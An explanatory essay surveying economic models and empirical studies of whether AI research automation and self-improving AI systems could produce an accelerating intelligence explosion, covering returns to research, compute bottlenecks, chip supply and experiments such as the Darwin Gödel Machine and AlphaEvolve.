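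A model that eventually breaks down can still be useful up to that point. If the loop with r = 1.4 stopped after ten doublings, efficiency would never come near infinity, but the software would still become 1,024 times as efficient in less than half the time that steady growth would take.

### Estimates of r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, provides evidence from many industries on fishing out. Research effort rose substantially while results per researcher fell sharply. For example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

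Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but growth in a closed loop still accelerates as long as β is smaller than λ, which means r is above 1. Chip density doubled about 20 times in four decades while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, which makes r roughly 5. Progress didn't explode, though, because chips weren't doing the research. Denser chips did not automatically increase research effort. For the American economy as a whole, where productivity grows far more slowly, the paper's estimates imply an r of about a third.

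Dividing one growth rate by another like this is the simplest way to estimate r. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared it with regression and Bayesian methods and applied such methods to software. They estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Stockfish has unusually good records because its volunteers test proposed changes in thousands of automated games. In the other fields, the estimates depend heavily on how one counts researchers. For example, if efficiency doubled 10 times while research effort doubled 8 times, r would be 1.25, but if effort had doubled 11 times, r would be about 0.9.

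Forethought drew on this research in its 2025 work on language models. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With λ at 1, the next doubling would take between 0.6 and 2.8 times as long as the last. Their simulations allowed r to fall as the software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

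These estimates of r may be too high, because AI researchers' supply of computers for experiments has grown rapidly. If those computers account for much of the past progress, then research input grew faster than the number of researchers, and the true r is lower. The estimates may also be too low, because A measures only how efficiently software does its work. Ord points out that this makes the model one of an "efficiency explosion", and roughly a lower bound, since an AI could also do research that made it more intelligent.

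GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, models capability and efficiency progress separately. Better capability lets AI take over more research tasks, and better efficiency lets it do more of the tasks it already handles. Tadepalli finds that, with a fixed supply of computers and human labour, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because neither can replace the other. An AI that does 95% of the tasks using almost no compute still has to wait for people to do the rest. Based on recent trends, he judges capability progress likely to be fast enough and efficiency progress to be "on the knife-edge". In simulations that drew values for the uncertain quantities at random, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in this result.

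The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) are more sceptical in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, which Smith (2026) summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They show that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This is evidence that β is above zero, as it is in most fields. It doesn't by itself put r below 1, since the chip industry had a very high r despite rising research costs. But rising costs do mean that the loop would have to generate much more research to keep going.

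Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extends the analysis to several connected loops. She finds that acceleration depends on the product of the *elasticities* around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. As an invented example, suppose 1% better AI gives a laboratory 0.3% more research, and 1% more research makes the AI 1.4% better. The product is 0.42, so each gain leads to another less than half as large, and the gains die out. If AI did all the research, the 0.3 could rise to 1 and the product to 1.4, and each gain would lead to a larger one. A laboratory's loop can therefore be weak today even if full automation would make it explosive.

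Wu roughly calculates that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be strengthening. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that they would have to be five to ten times stronger for that. He also thinks automating all of the research would not remove the diminishing returns. His estimate differs from Forethought's partly because he asks how much more intelligent the AI becomes, and doubling an AI's efficiency may not make it much better at the hardest problems.

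### How the generation time limits growth

Ord borrows the term *generation time* from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. The nuclear case shows how much it matters. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, so the reaction took about 1,155 generations to double. Because some neutrons emerged several seconds late, a generation took about a tenth of a second on average, and the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. Without the late neutrons, a generation would have taken about a thousandth of a second. With the same growth per generation, the reaction would then have doubled about every second, far too fast to control by hand.

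The growth equation has no generation time, because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice, a better training method helps the next round of research only after somebody has used it to train a model. Suppose A starts at 1 and each turn of a loop adds A² to it. In a continuous version, A becomes infinite at time 1. If each turn takes a month, A rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first four months and 3,263,442 in the fifth. This is extremely fast, but A is finite on any date, because only a finite number of turns have taken place and each has added a finite amount.

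Ord shows that in a loop with distinct turns, A can reach infinity by some date only if two conditions hold. The turns must get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and A must grow without limit. He calls the first the "Zeno condition", after Zeno's paradox about a runner who must complete infinitely many stages. Turns that each take half as long as the last satisfy it, but turns of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on do not. If no turn can be shorter than some minimum, even a minute, A cannot reach infinity in a finite time.

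He compares two artificial loops to show how little the size of each gain has to do with whether A reaches infinity in a finite time. In the first, the n-th turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A never reaches infinity, because the turns don't shrink quickly enough. In the second, the n-th turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, yet A does reach infinity. But if both loops start with A at 1, A has more than 600 digits after just over two years in the first, while in the second it takes about 100 years to reach infinity and grows very slowly for most of that time. Whether a curve reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it grows over any period people care about.

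Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. For example, if A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues, it will be about 310 times its original size after a year but will always remain finite. The simple growth equation can't produce this kind of growth, because any r above 1 makes A reach infinity at a finite date. Ord argues that it becomes the default form of accelerating growth once the model includes distinct turns.

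The shortest possible generation time depends on what the loop is improving. An AI can rewrite its *scaffold* (the software that manages a model's instructions and tools) in seconds. Designing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of gains soon if nothing else improves, since the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

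He thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through four phases. While people do the research, progress is exponential at its present rate. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and progress accelerates. As the generation time nears its minimum, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the system approaches some ceiling and the gains shrink. If he is right, the acceleration is temporary, and how much it raises the rate of progress depends on how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

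It would be hard to tell which phase had begun while it was happening. A measured r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but it describes only the period measured, and r might fall the following year. Values of r just below and just above 1 are also hard to distinguish. At r = 0.95 each doubling takes about 4% longer than the last, and at r = 1.05 it takes about 3% less time. Noisy data on a few doublings could easily hide that difference.

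The choice of measure can also mislead. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes has gone to infinity, but the system may be no better at harder tasks. Ord gives the same warning about *time horizons*, a common measure of AI progress based on how long a task takes a skilled person. An AI could have an infinite time horizon on one set of tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

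A self-improvement loop can cause trouble even if it eventually stops accelerating. If automated research made progress ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed constant, each year would bring as many advances as ten years did before.

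## Can the loop speed up if the supply of computers does not?

Even if AI did all the thinking in AI research, its ideas would still need testing, and testing a new way to train models means training models. The growth equation behind r treats research effort as a single quantity, but that effort combines researchers' work with computing. Better software could multiply the number of AI researchers long before more computers arrive. Whether the loop could then keep accelerating depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, and the main attempt to measure this produced two opposite results.

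### What laboratories use their computers for

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and models that the company never released. Final training runs made up 12.3% of this spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

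Companies spend so much on experiments because a long training run is expensive, and they want to be sure they have the right algorithm before committing to one. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, makes this point in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Companies can test some ideas on a small model in an hour, but the benefits of others may only appear in a model that costs millions of dollars to train.

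AI systems that do research need computers, as their experiments do, so if the supply is fixed, every extra copy leaves less computing for experiments. Wu and her co-authors cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### The elasticity of substitution

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. A taxi firm with one driver per car, for example, adds no journeys by hiring a second driver for each car on the same shift. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and a firm can keep growing by adding only one of them. Below 1, they are *complements*, and the scarce one eventually limits output.

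The standard formula, with equal weights for the two inputs, is

F = (½ K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Here F is effective research input, K is computing for experiments, L is research labour and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. Let K and L both equal 1 today, then multiply L by 100 and leave K alone. If σ is 0.5, all the exponents are −1, so

F = 1/(½ + ½ × 1/100) = 1.98.

Infinite labour would only remove the last term, so F cannot exceed 2 in this case. If σ is 2 instead, the inner exponents are ½ and the outer exponent is 2, so F = (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30.

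| Elasticity | Research input with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 30 | None |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, which argued that if labour and computing are complements, an acceleration driven by software lasts only until computing runs short. Nobody had a good estimate of when that would happen, but complements are common elsewhere in the economy, such as in manufacturing.

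However, the table shows that software progress can still speed up a lot when researchers and computers are complements. The same essay finds that, with an elasticity of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a year's worth would take about 12 days.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the elasticity changes the condition for explosive growth. They assumed a fixed supply of computers and an AI that could fully replace human researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, growth is explosive when r is above 1, as before. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above 1, which is harder to meet. If it is below 1, growth is explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that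 case a human research team of constant size could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They then estimated the elasticity for four laboratories from 27 yearly observations, using data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. The elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of computing to employees rises when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. The ratio rises a lot if a laboratory can easily substitute between computing and employees, and doesn't change if it needs them in fixed proportions.

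When they counted raw computing, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. They also counted *near-frontier experiments*, meaning tests close to the size of a laboratory's current models, by dividing the laboratory's research computing by the computing it used to train its models that year. The elasticity was then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

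A hypothetical example shows how the same records can support both answers. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a laboratory buys 100 times as much of it per researcher, the elasticity is 2, because 100 is 10². But if the laboratory's models also take 100 times as much computing to train, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is zero, because the number per researcher did not fall when their relative cost rose. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers need computing in general or experiments that keep up with the size of the latest models.

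The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct records of research computing. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's research computing cost a third as much as its training computing in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. As they point out, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The figures from Denain and Wu imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs, though the two sources may define "training" differently. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

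The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements and similar sources. Leaving out the 2024 data or using only DeepMind's made little difference to either estimate. But when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate for raw computing fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, although the new estimate is below 1 instead of above it, and its margin of error includes 1.

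The data for raw computing are better. But if raw computing were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely. In 2026 Wu, Whitfill and seven co-authors described the results as inconclusive.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, considered the middle case, an elasticity of 1. They estimated that since late 2022 OpenAI's computing had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency had roughly tripled each year. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, because computing takes up about two-thirds of research spending. These figures put r, the return when computing and labour grow together, at about 0.96. If only AI labour grows, the return falls to about 0.32. Their other estimates of r, which used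 the number of published papers as the measure of research effort, had central values above 1, but all fell below 1 after the same adjustment.

This calculation assumes that each input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes, which is true only if companies divide their budgets well. It also leaves out ideas that OpenAI took from academic research. Ho and Whitfill think that including academia would probably show slower growth in research effort and so a higher r. Even so, the calculation shows that the result depends heavily on how experiments are treated. GovAI found roughly even odds of an explosion in simulations that, by design, leave out the computing used for experiments.

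### Getting more from each experiment

Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as equally good, so their estimates are about adding *more* researchers. Much better researchers might learn more from the same computers.

Making fewer mistakes would allow more useful experiments on the same computers. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less fully than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If half of the computing for experiments is wasted, an AI that made no mistakes could double the number of useful experiments, but only once. Better judgement about what to test could bring a larger gain. If one idea in 20 works, a researcher who always picked the right one would need a twentieth of the experiments. That gain is limited too, and nobody can predict every result without running the test.

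Smaller experiments may have more potential. If a laboratory can reliably predict how a method will work in a full-size model from tests a thousandth of the size, it can run 1,000 tests with the computing power needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model but hold it constant. If AI researchers could increase it as they improved, the shortage of computing would ease. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, 100 times as much labour multiplied research input by only 1.98. With ten times as many useful experiments as well, research input would be multiplied by about 18.

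Better software can also reduce the computing that each experiment needs. When a new training method halves the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, the same computers can run twice as many tests at that level. Experiments could then grow along with labour, so neither would limit the other. But this only works while the laboratory keeps testing models of the same ability. If it uses the saving to test its ideas on stronger models instead, it can't run any more tests than before.

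The limit in the formula also depends on the starting point, and the limit of 2 assumes that computing and research labour are in balance today. Between 2012 and 2025, by a rough estimate, the computing available for AI experiments grew 100-million-fold, while research labour grew perhaps several thousand-fold. If the two had been in balance in 2012, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would now be by far the scarcer input, and having 100 times as many would make research almost 100 times as productive. A sceptic can reply that the models have grown too, so the number of near-frontier experiments has hardly risen and may even have fallen. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because of the same disagreement over what to count.

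### Do small tests predict large models?

The case for relying on small experiments depends on whether improvements found in small models also work in large ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson calls this a crux of the debate about a software intelligence explosion. If the most important advances show up only in large models, a laboratory with a fixed supply of computers would have trouble finding them, however clever its researchers were.

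Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress in AI software may come from a few scale-dependent innovations, which help large models more than small ones. These can make software research look more productive than it is, because researchers usually estimate software progress as whatever improvement the growth in computing doesn't explain. For example, a training method might cut the computing needed by half in small models and by nine-tenths in large ones. When a laboratory moves from small models to large ones, the saving rises from twofold to tenfold, so measured software efficiency improves fivefold even though nobody has discovered anything new. This kind of progress would stop if the supply of computers were fixed.

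Wu and her co-authors cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that software for the main phase of training improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Over five years, those rates would compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold, so a laboratory that trained only small models would have seen less than a tenth of the improvement. But even the slower rate doubles efficiency about every 20 months, so some substantial progress has not required the largest models.

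Scale-dependent progress is another reason earlier estimates of r may be too high. But Epoch AI also argues that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and correcting this would raise r.

Some improvements take little compute to test at any scale. Engineers can time faster code in minutes and check that its output is the same, whereas a new network design may need a long training run. Wu and her co-authors expect AI to help more with work that takes little compute to check, and think this could produce temporary "growth spurts". By Amdahl's law, if a training run divides its time equally between two procedures, speeding up only one of them can at most double the run's speed. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

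Laboratories could measure much of this directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly sized computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones. Wu and her co-authors suggest randomly varying both labour and computing, perhaps with AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But testing whether a method works in the largest models requires enough computing to train one, which few organisations outside the leading companies have.

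### When AI also increases the supply of computers

The ceilings in the table exist only because the supply of computing stays fixed. If labour and computing both rise 100-fold, research input rises 100-fold, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. A loop that produces more computers as well as better software could therefore keep accelerating even if labour and computing were perfect complements.

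Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops: the software loop, one in which AI designs better chips, and one in which AI helps to produce more chips. Revenue connects them, because better models earn more money to buy chips and data, which help to train better models.

Wu and her co-authors show that the loops can sustain acceleration together even when each is too weak to do so alone. In their model, acceleration requires the combined strength of three channels to exceed 1. In an invented example, the software loop has a strength of 0.6, spending the extra revenue on training and data adds 0.3, and spending it on computers for research adds 0.2, for a total of 1.1. The revenue can be a whole economy's or a single company's.

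Companies have already begun to expand in this way. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. But Wu and her co-authors note that AI laboratories fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue. This growth could therefore slow if investors became less confident about what AI will earn.

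The world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, so a shortage of computing would not stop AI research. But if research and chips were strict complements, research could not get far ahead of the chip supply, which depends on slow physical work.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that an order for tens of thousands of chips of an existing type takes roughly half a year to arrive. A new design typically takes months to manufacture after engineers finish it, and a new factory takes years to build and equip. Data centres need electricity, and new power stations and grid connections can also take years. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that only a few companies make. A working data centre requires all of these, so a shortage of any one can hold back the rest. If factories made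 twice as many processors but only 20% more memory, companies could assemble only about 20% more chips of the same design.

AI could shorten some of these delays. Better chip designs are probably the quickest route, since existing factories can often make them. AI might also help factories produce more chips with the same equipment, or eventually control robots that build new factories. But as with physical experiments, faster thinking removes only part of the delay.

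Cost could also become a limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reported in May 2026 that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, and that much faster growth in chip production would require dramatic changes in the economy. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion, it would reach $16 trillion after four years, about half of current US annual output. Companies could hardly sustain that unless AI made the economy much larger.

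A 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Wu and her co-authors, showed little sign of this. About nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Their forecasts may be too low, but growth on that scale would fall far short of paying for an annual doubling.

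## Do today's self-improving systems get better at improving themselves?

Models of explosive growth assume that AI can get better at improving AI. Researchers have built small systems that attempt this, usually by letting a language model rewrite the software around it or the procedure for training a model. Most of these systems' scores rise, but few researchers have tested whether later versions are better at making improvements than earlier ones. In the few direct tests, the later version usually did better, but these tests don't show whether the gains would continue.

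### Why a rising score is not enough

A system improves itself recursively only if its later versions find improvements faster, or find larger ones, than its earlier versions would from the same starting point. To test this, researchers can give the old and new improvers identical copies of a system and the same budget, then compare the results on tasks that neither improver has used. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this a *swap test*. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sets a similar standard and also requires that the system go on to use its revised improver.

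Scores can rise through luck alone. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes that make no real difference, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if the errors in the scores are random and independent, the loop will accept about four of the changes. If those errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the final score will be about 7.5 points above the first on average, but a fresh test would show no gain.

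Real gains can mislead too, because a system and its improver usually change together. Suppose systems A and B both score zero, but any improver would add 10 points to A and 80 to B. If a loop's early improver worked on A and its later one on B, the later one would look eight times as good, even though both are equally good. An improver may also get better while its gains shrink, because the system is approaching the highest possible score.

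### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests on programming tasks instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each iteration, an agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. If the modified agent can still edit code, it joins an archive. The system then picks the next agent to modify, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.

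After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20%. Its new features included more precise editing tools and a procedure for trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of the gain on the 50 tasks therefore probably came from luck or from fitting them too closely. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in language model fees.

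Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that a better coding agent is also a better improver, since rewriting an agent is a coding task. If they are right, Walsh's distinction between doing a task well and improving one's ability at it matters much less in programming than elsewhere. As a partial check, they ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version's gains soon tapered off. Letting the improver change therefore helped over a whole run. However, the improvers in the two versions worked on different agents, so the comparison doesn't show what a late improver would have achieved with an early agent.

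An agent's score may also be a poor predictor of how well its successors will do. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only the highest scorer would have abandoned that line. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the later systems reviewed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) applies the same idea to the written instructions that agents follow, since instructions that score well now may still lead to weak successors.

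### Comparing old and new improvers

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed component that decides what each agent should try to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which the agents can rewrite that component too. The researchers first ran the new system on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training simulated robots. During these runs, the agents added a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked. The researchers then froze improvers from these runs and gave them 50 iterations on a new task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

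Starting from the same basic grading program, the original improver typically made no progress, while the evolved one typically produced a program whose grades matched the experts' 62% of the time. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that an improver has got better. But the basic program scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format, not from better grading.

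The advantage also shrank over a longer run. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared 200 iterations starting from evolved agents with 200 starting from the original agent. The improver could keep changing in both cases. The runs from evolved agents reached 64% and those from the original reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Starting with a better improver saved time but did not clearly lead to a better final result.

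The researchers ran the new system on programming for 80 iterations, as in the original experiment. It gained 18 points on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with about 17 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Letting agents rewrite the whole improver therefore made little difference in programming, where the older system already worked. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

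Few other studies include a direct comparison. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched a preprint server for work on recursive self-improvement posted up to mid-October 2026. They found 90 studies whose authors described their own system as recursive, 26 of which claimed a better improver. Twenty-three of those 26 reported some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test with equal budgets. They did not count *Hyperagents*, because its main transfer test moves the improver together with the agent it had been working on. The version dated November 2026 includes a test of the improver alone, which seems to meet their standard.

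Three of the four swap tests favoured the later improver. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes a model's training data, software and weights, and also revises how it chooses those changes. In its swap test, the original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points, while the updated one raised an identical copy's score by 7.2, nearly 50% more for the same budget. However, this result comes from a single comparison by the improver's own developers.

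The other swap test used STOP, a program that asks a language model to improve other programs and then applies itself to its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round when STOP used GPT-4, but fell when it used weaker models. A system that rewrites its own improver can therefore get worse if its model isn't good enough at the task.

Published results are probably more favorable than the full set of experiments would show. The new process did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons of any kind, which is suspiciously one-sided for such an experimental field. Only 22% of the 90 studies checked the results of at least two complete runs, so most offer little evidence that a success would happen again. Some studies do report inconclusive results, as AIDE² did for its comparison of improvers.

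Even a careful swap test usually covers only one step. If MetaRSI's improver kept improving, but each increase was half the size of the last, as in Walsh's series, no version would ever add more than 9.5 points to the same starting system. To detect acceleration, researchers would need to run swap tests on many generations of improvers and record how long each generation took to produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng list one study that tested the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 on the same starting agent, with favourable results, but the study did not state that the budgets were equal.

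### AlphaEvolve and the models behind it

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs, and some of the programs it has improved help to train the language models it runs on. A language model makes variations on the best programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores them (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster code for multiplying matrices among AlphaEvolve's applications.

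DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a group of matrix calculations used to train Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the calculations took up only about 5% of training time, so making them infinitely fast would have saved at most about 5%.

If each turn of the loop cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 turns, or more than 34 years at six months a turn. Actual progress could be faster, because AlphaEvolve can work on many parts of the process at once and might find larger savings elsewhere. DeepMind also said that the search took days, while engineers would have needed months. That saving could speed up research more than the 1% does, if the engineers can use their time on other valuable work.

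AlphaEvolve's models thus helped make their successors cheaper to train, but this doesn't show that the successors made AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements. Lu argues more generally that a more efficient training method doesn't by itself prove that later models have gained a new ability. DeepMind could test for recursion by running AlphaEvolve on the same problems with an older and a newer Gemini model, then measuring how much of any difference in results came from AlphaEvolve's own discoveries.

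People also have to tell AlphaEvolve what to look for, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using the system, found that they spent many months working out how to express their goals. They kept discovering constraints they had not thought to include, and had to add them before the search would produce valid solutions.

### A training loop that ran without people

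*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) automated *post-training*, the further training of an existing model to improve its behaviour or its performance on particular tasks. Agents worked for several weeks on a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters, which was entered in NVIDIA's public contest on logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same training program, which people had written and checked. One agent ran it unchanged to measure random variation, while the other seven tried different data or training methods. A coordinating agent then used the results to rewrite the instructions for the next round.

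The starting program scored 0.80 on the contest's public leaderboard, and the four rounds raised its score to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86. The best human entry at the time scored 0.87. On 1 June 2026, the system ranked eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries.

In the third round, the agents' internal test score jumped from 0.84 to 0.93, largely because they had improved the model on equation puzzles, its weakest type, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When the agents gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on those puzzles fell but the leaderboard score did not. This suggested that equation puzzles were no longer what held the model back. The coordinating agent therefore told the agents to look for changes that would raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. In the fourth round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score reached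 its highest value.

Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery because the system changed what it treated as evidence of progress. This ability is valuable because a loop that kept optimizing its internal score would have wasted the fourth round. But people had already told the system to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for a gap between the two scores, and it could not change those rules. Without the leaderboard score, it would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The system also consulted the leaderboard after every round, so 0.86 is not a fully independent measure of its success.

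This experiment comes close to a swap test, because every round restarted from the same model. Later instructions led to better results than earlier ones. However, the instructions also passed on the best settings found so far, so part of the improvement came from inherited solutions rather than a better way of finding them. A fairer test would remove those settings and use the first and last sets of instructions on a new model. The Nemotron model never replaced the agents that trained it, so its gains could not make them better researchers.

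Model size limited how much the system could learn. A training experiment on a model with about 124 million parameters can take five minutes, so researchers can easily repeat it to average out random variation. With 30 billion parameters, feedback on each experiment took hours or days, and every repeat required another full training run. Shi and colleagues ran the whole four-round process only once.

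### Repeated training without better methods

The coordinating agent in A-Evolve-Training kept a list of failed ideas so that later rounds would not waste compute on them. In *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether such knowledge builds up when a laboratory trains a model repeatedly. They call it *scientific amnesia* when a process keeps updating a model without getting better at training it. The model may retain everything it learned while the people or programs training it rediscover the same settings each time.

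Researchers at Meta put a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through three rounds of training on programming problems, with each round starting from the previous round's model. They compared five ways of choosing the training settings. The simplest picked settings at random, and another followed a fixed, cautious schedule. Two others used the results of earlier rounds, either by reusing what had worked on similar problems or by statistical optimisation. The most elaborate combined a long-term memory with a small language model that reasoned about what to try next.

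In preliminary trials of a single round, all five methods raised the model's success rate at some point during training. Over three rounds, the peak success rate rose only with the fixed schedule, from 56% to 69%, and fell with the other four methods, including the most elaborate. Chen and colleagues' survey describes scientific amnesia as behaviour improving from one round to the next while knowledge of method fails to accumulate. These results only partly fit that description, because most of the improvement happened within rounds.

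The evidence for amnesia is weak. The first round used easy problems and the third used problems of medium difficulty, so the peaks may have fallen because the problems got harder. The main experiment ran each method only once. When the researchers repeated it up to three times per method, they found no statistically significant differences between the methods. Lin and colleagues present their work as a diagnosis and don't claim to have found a remedy. They recommend that companies check whether each round of training makes the next one easier, which is a practical version of the test for recursion.

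### Why the gains level off

Each of these systems can change some parts of the improvement process but not others.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Evaluator | Direct test of the improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model and the choice of parents | Programming benchmarks | None |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including its improver | The language model and, in the main tests, the choice of parents | Tasks in four fields | Evolved improver did better over 50 iterations |
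| MetaRSI | Data, software, weights and the policy for improving them | The final evaluator | Tests on code and science questions | Updated improver added 7.2 points, original 4.9 |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, some of them used to train Gemini | The goal the user sets | Usually a scoring program from the user | None |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training methods and search instructions | The starting program and the ground rules | Internal tests and a public leaderboard | None |
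| Repeated post-training at Meta | The model's weights and training settings | The range of settings to choose from | Programming tests | None |

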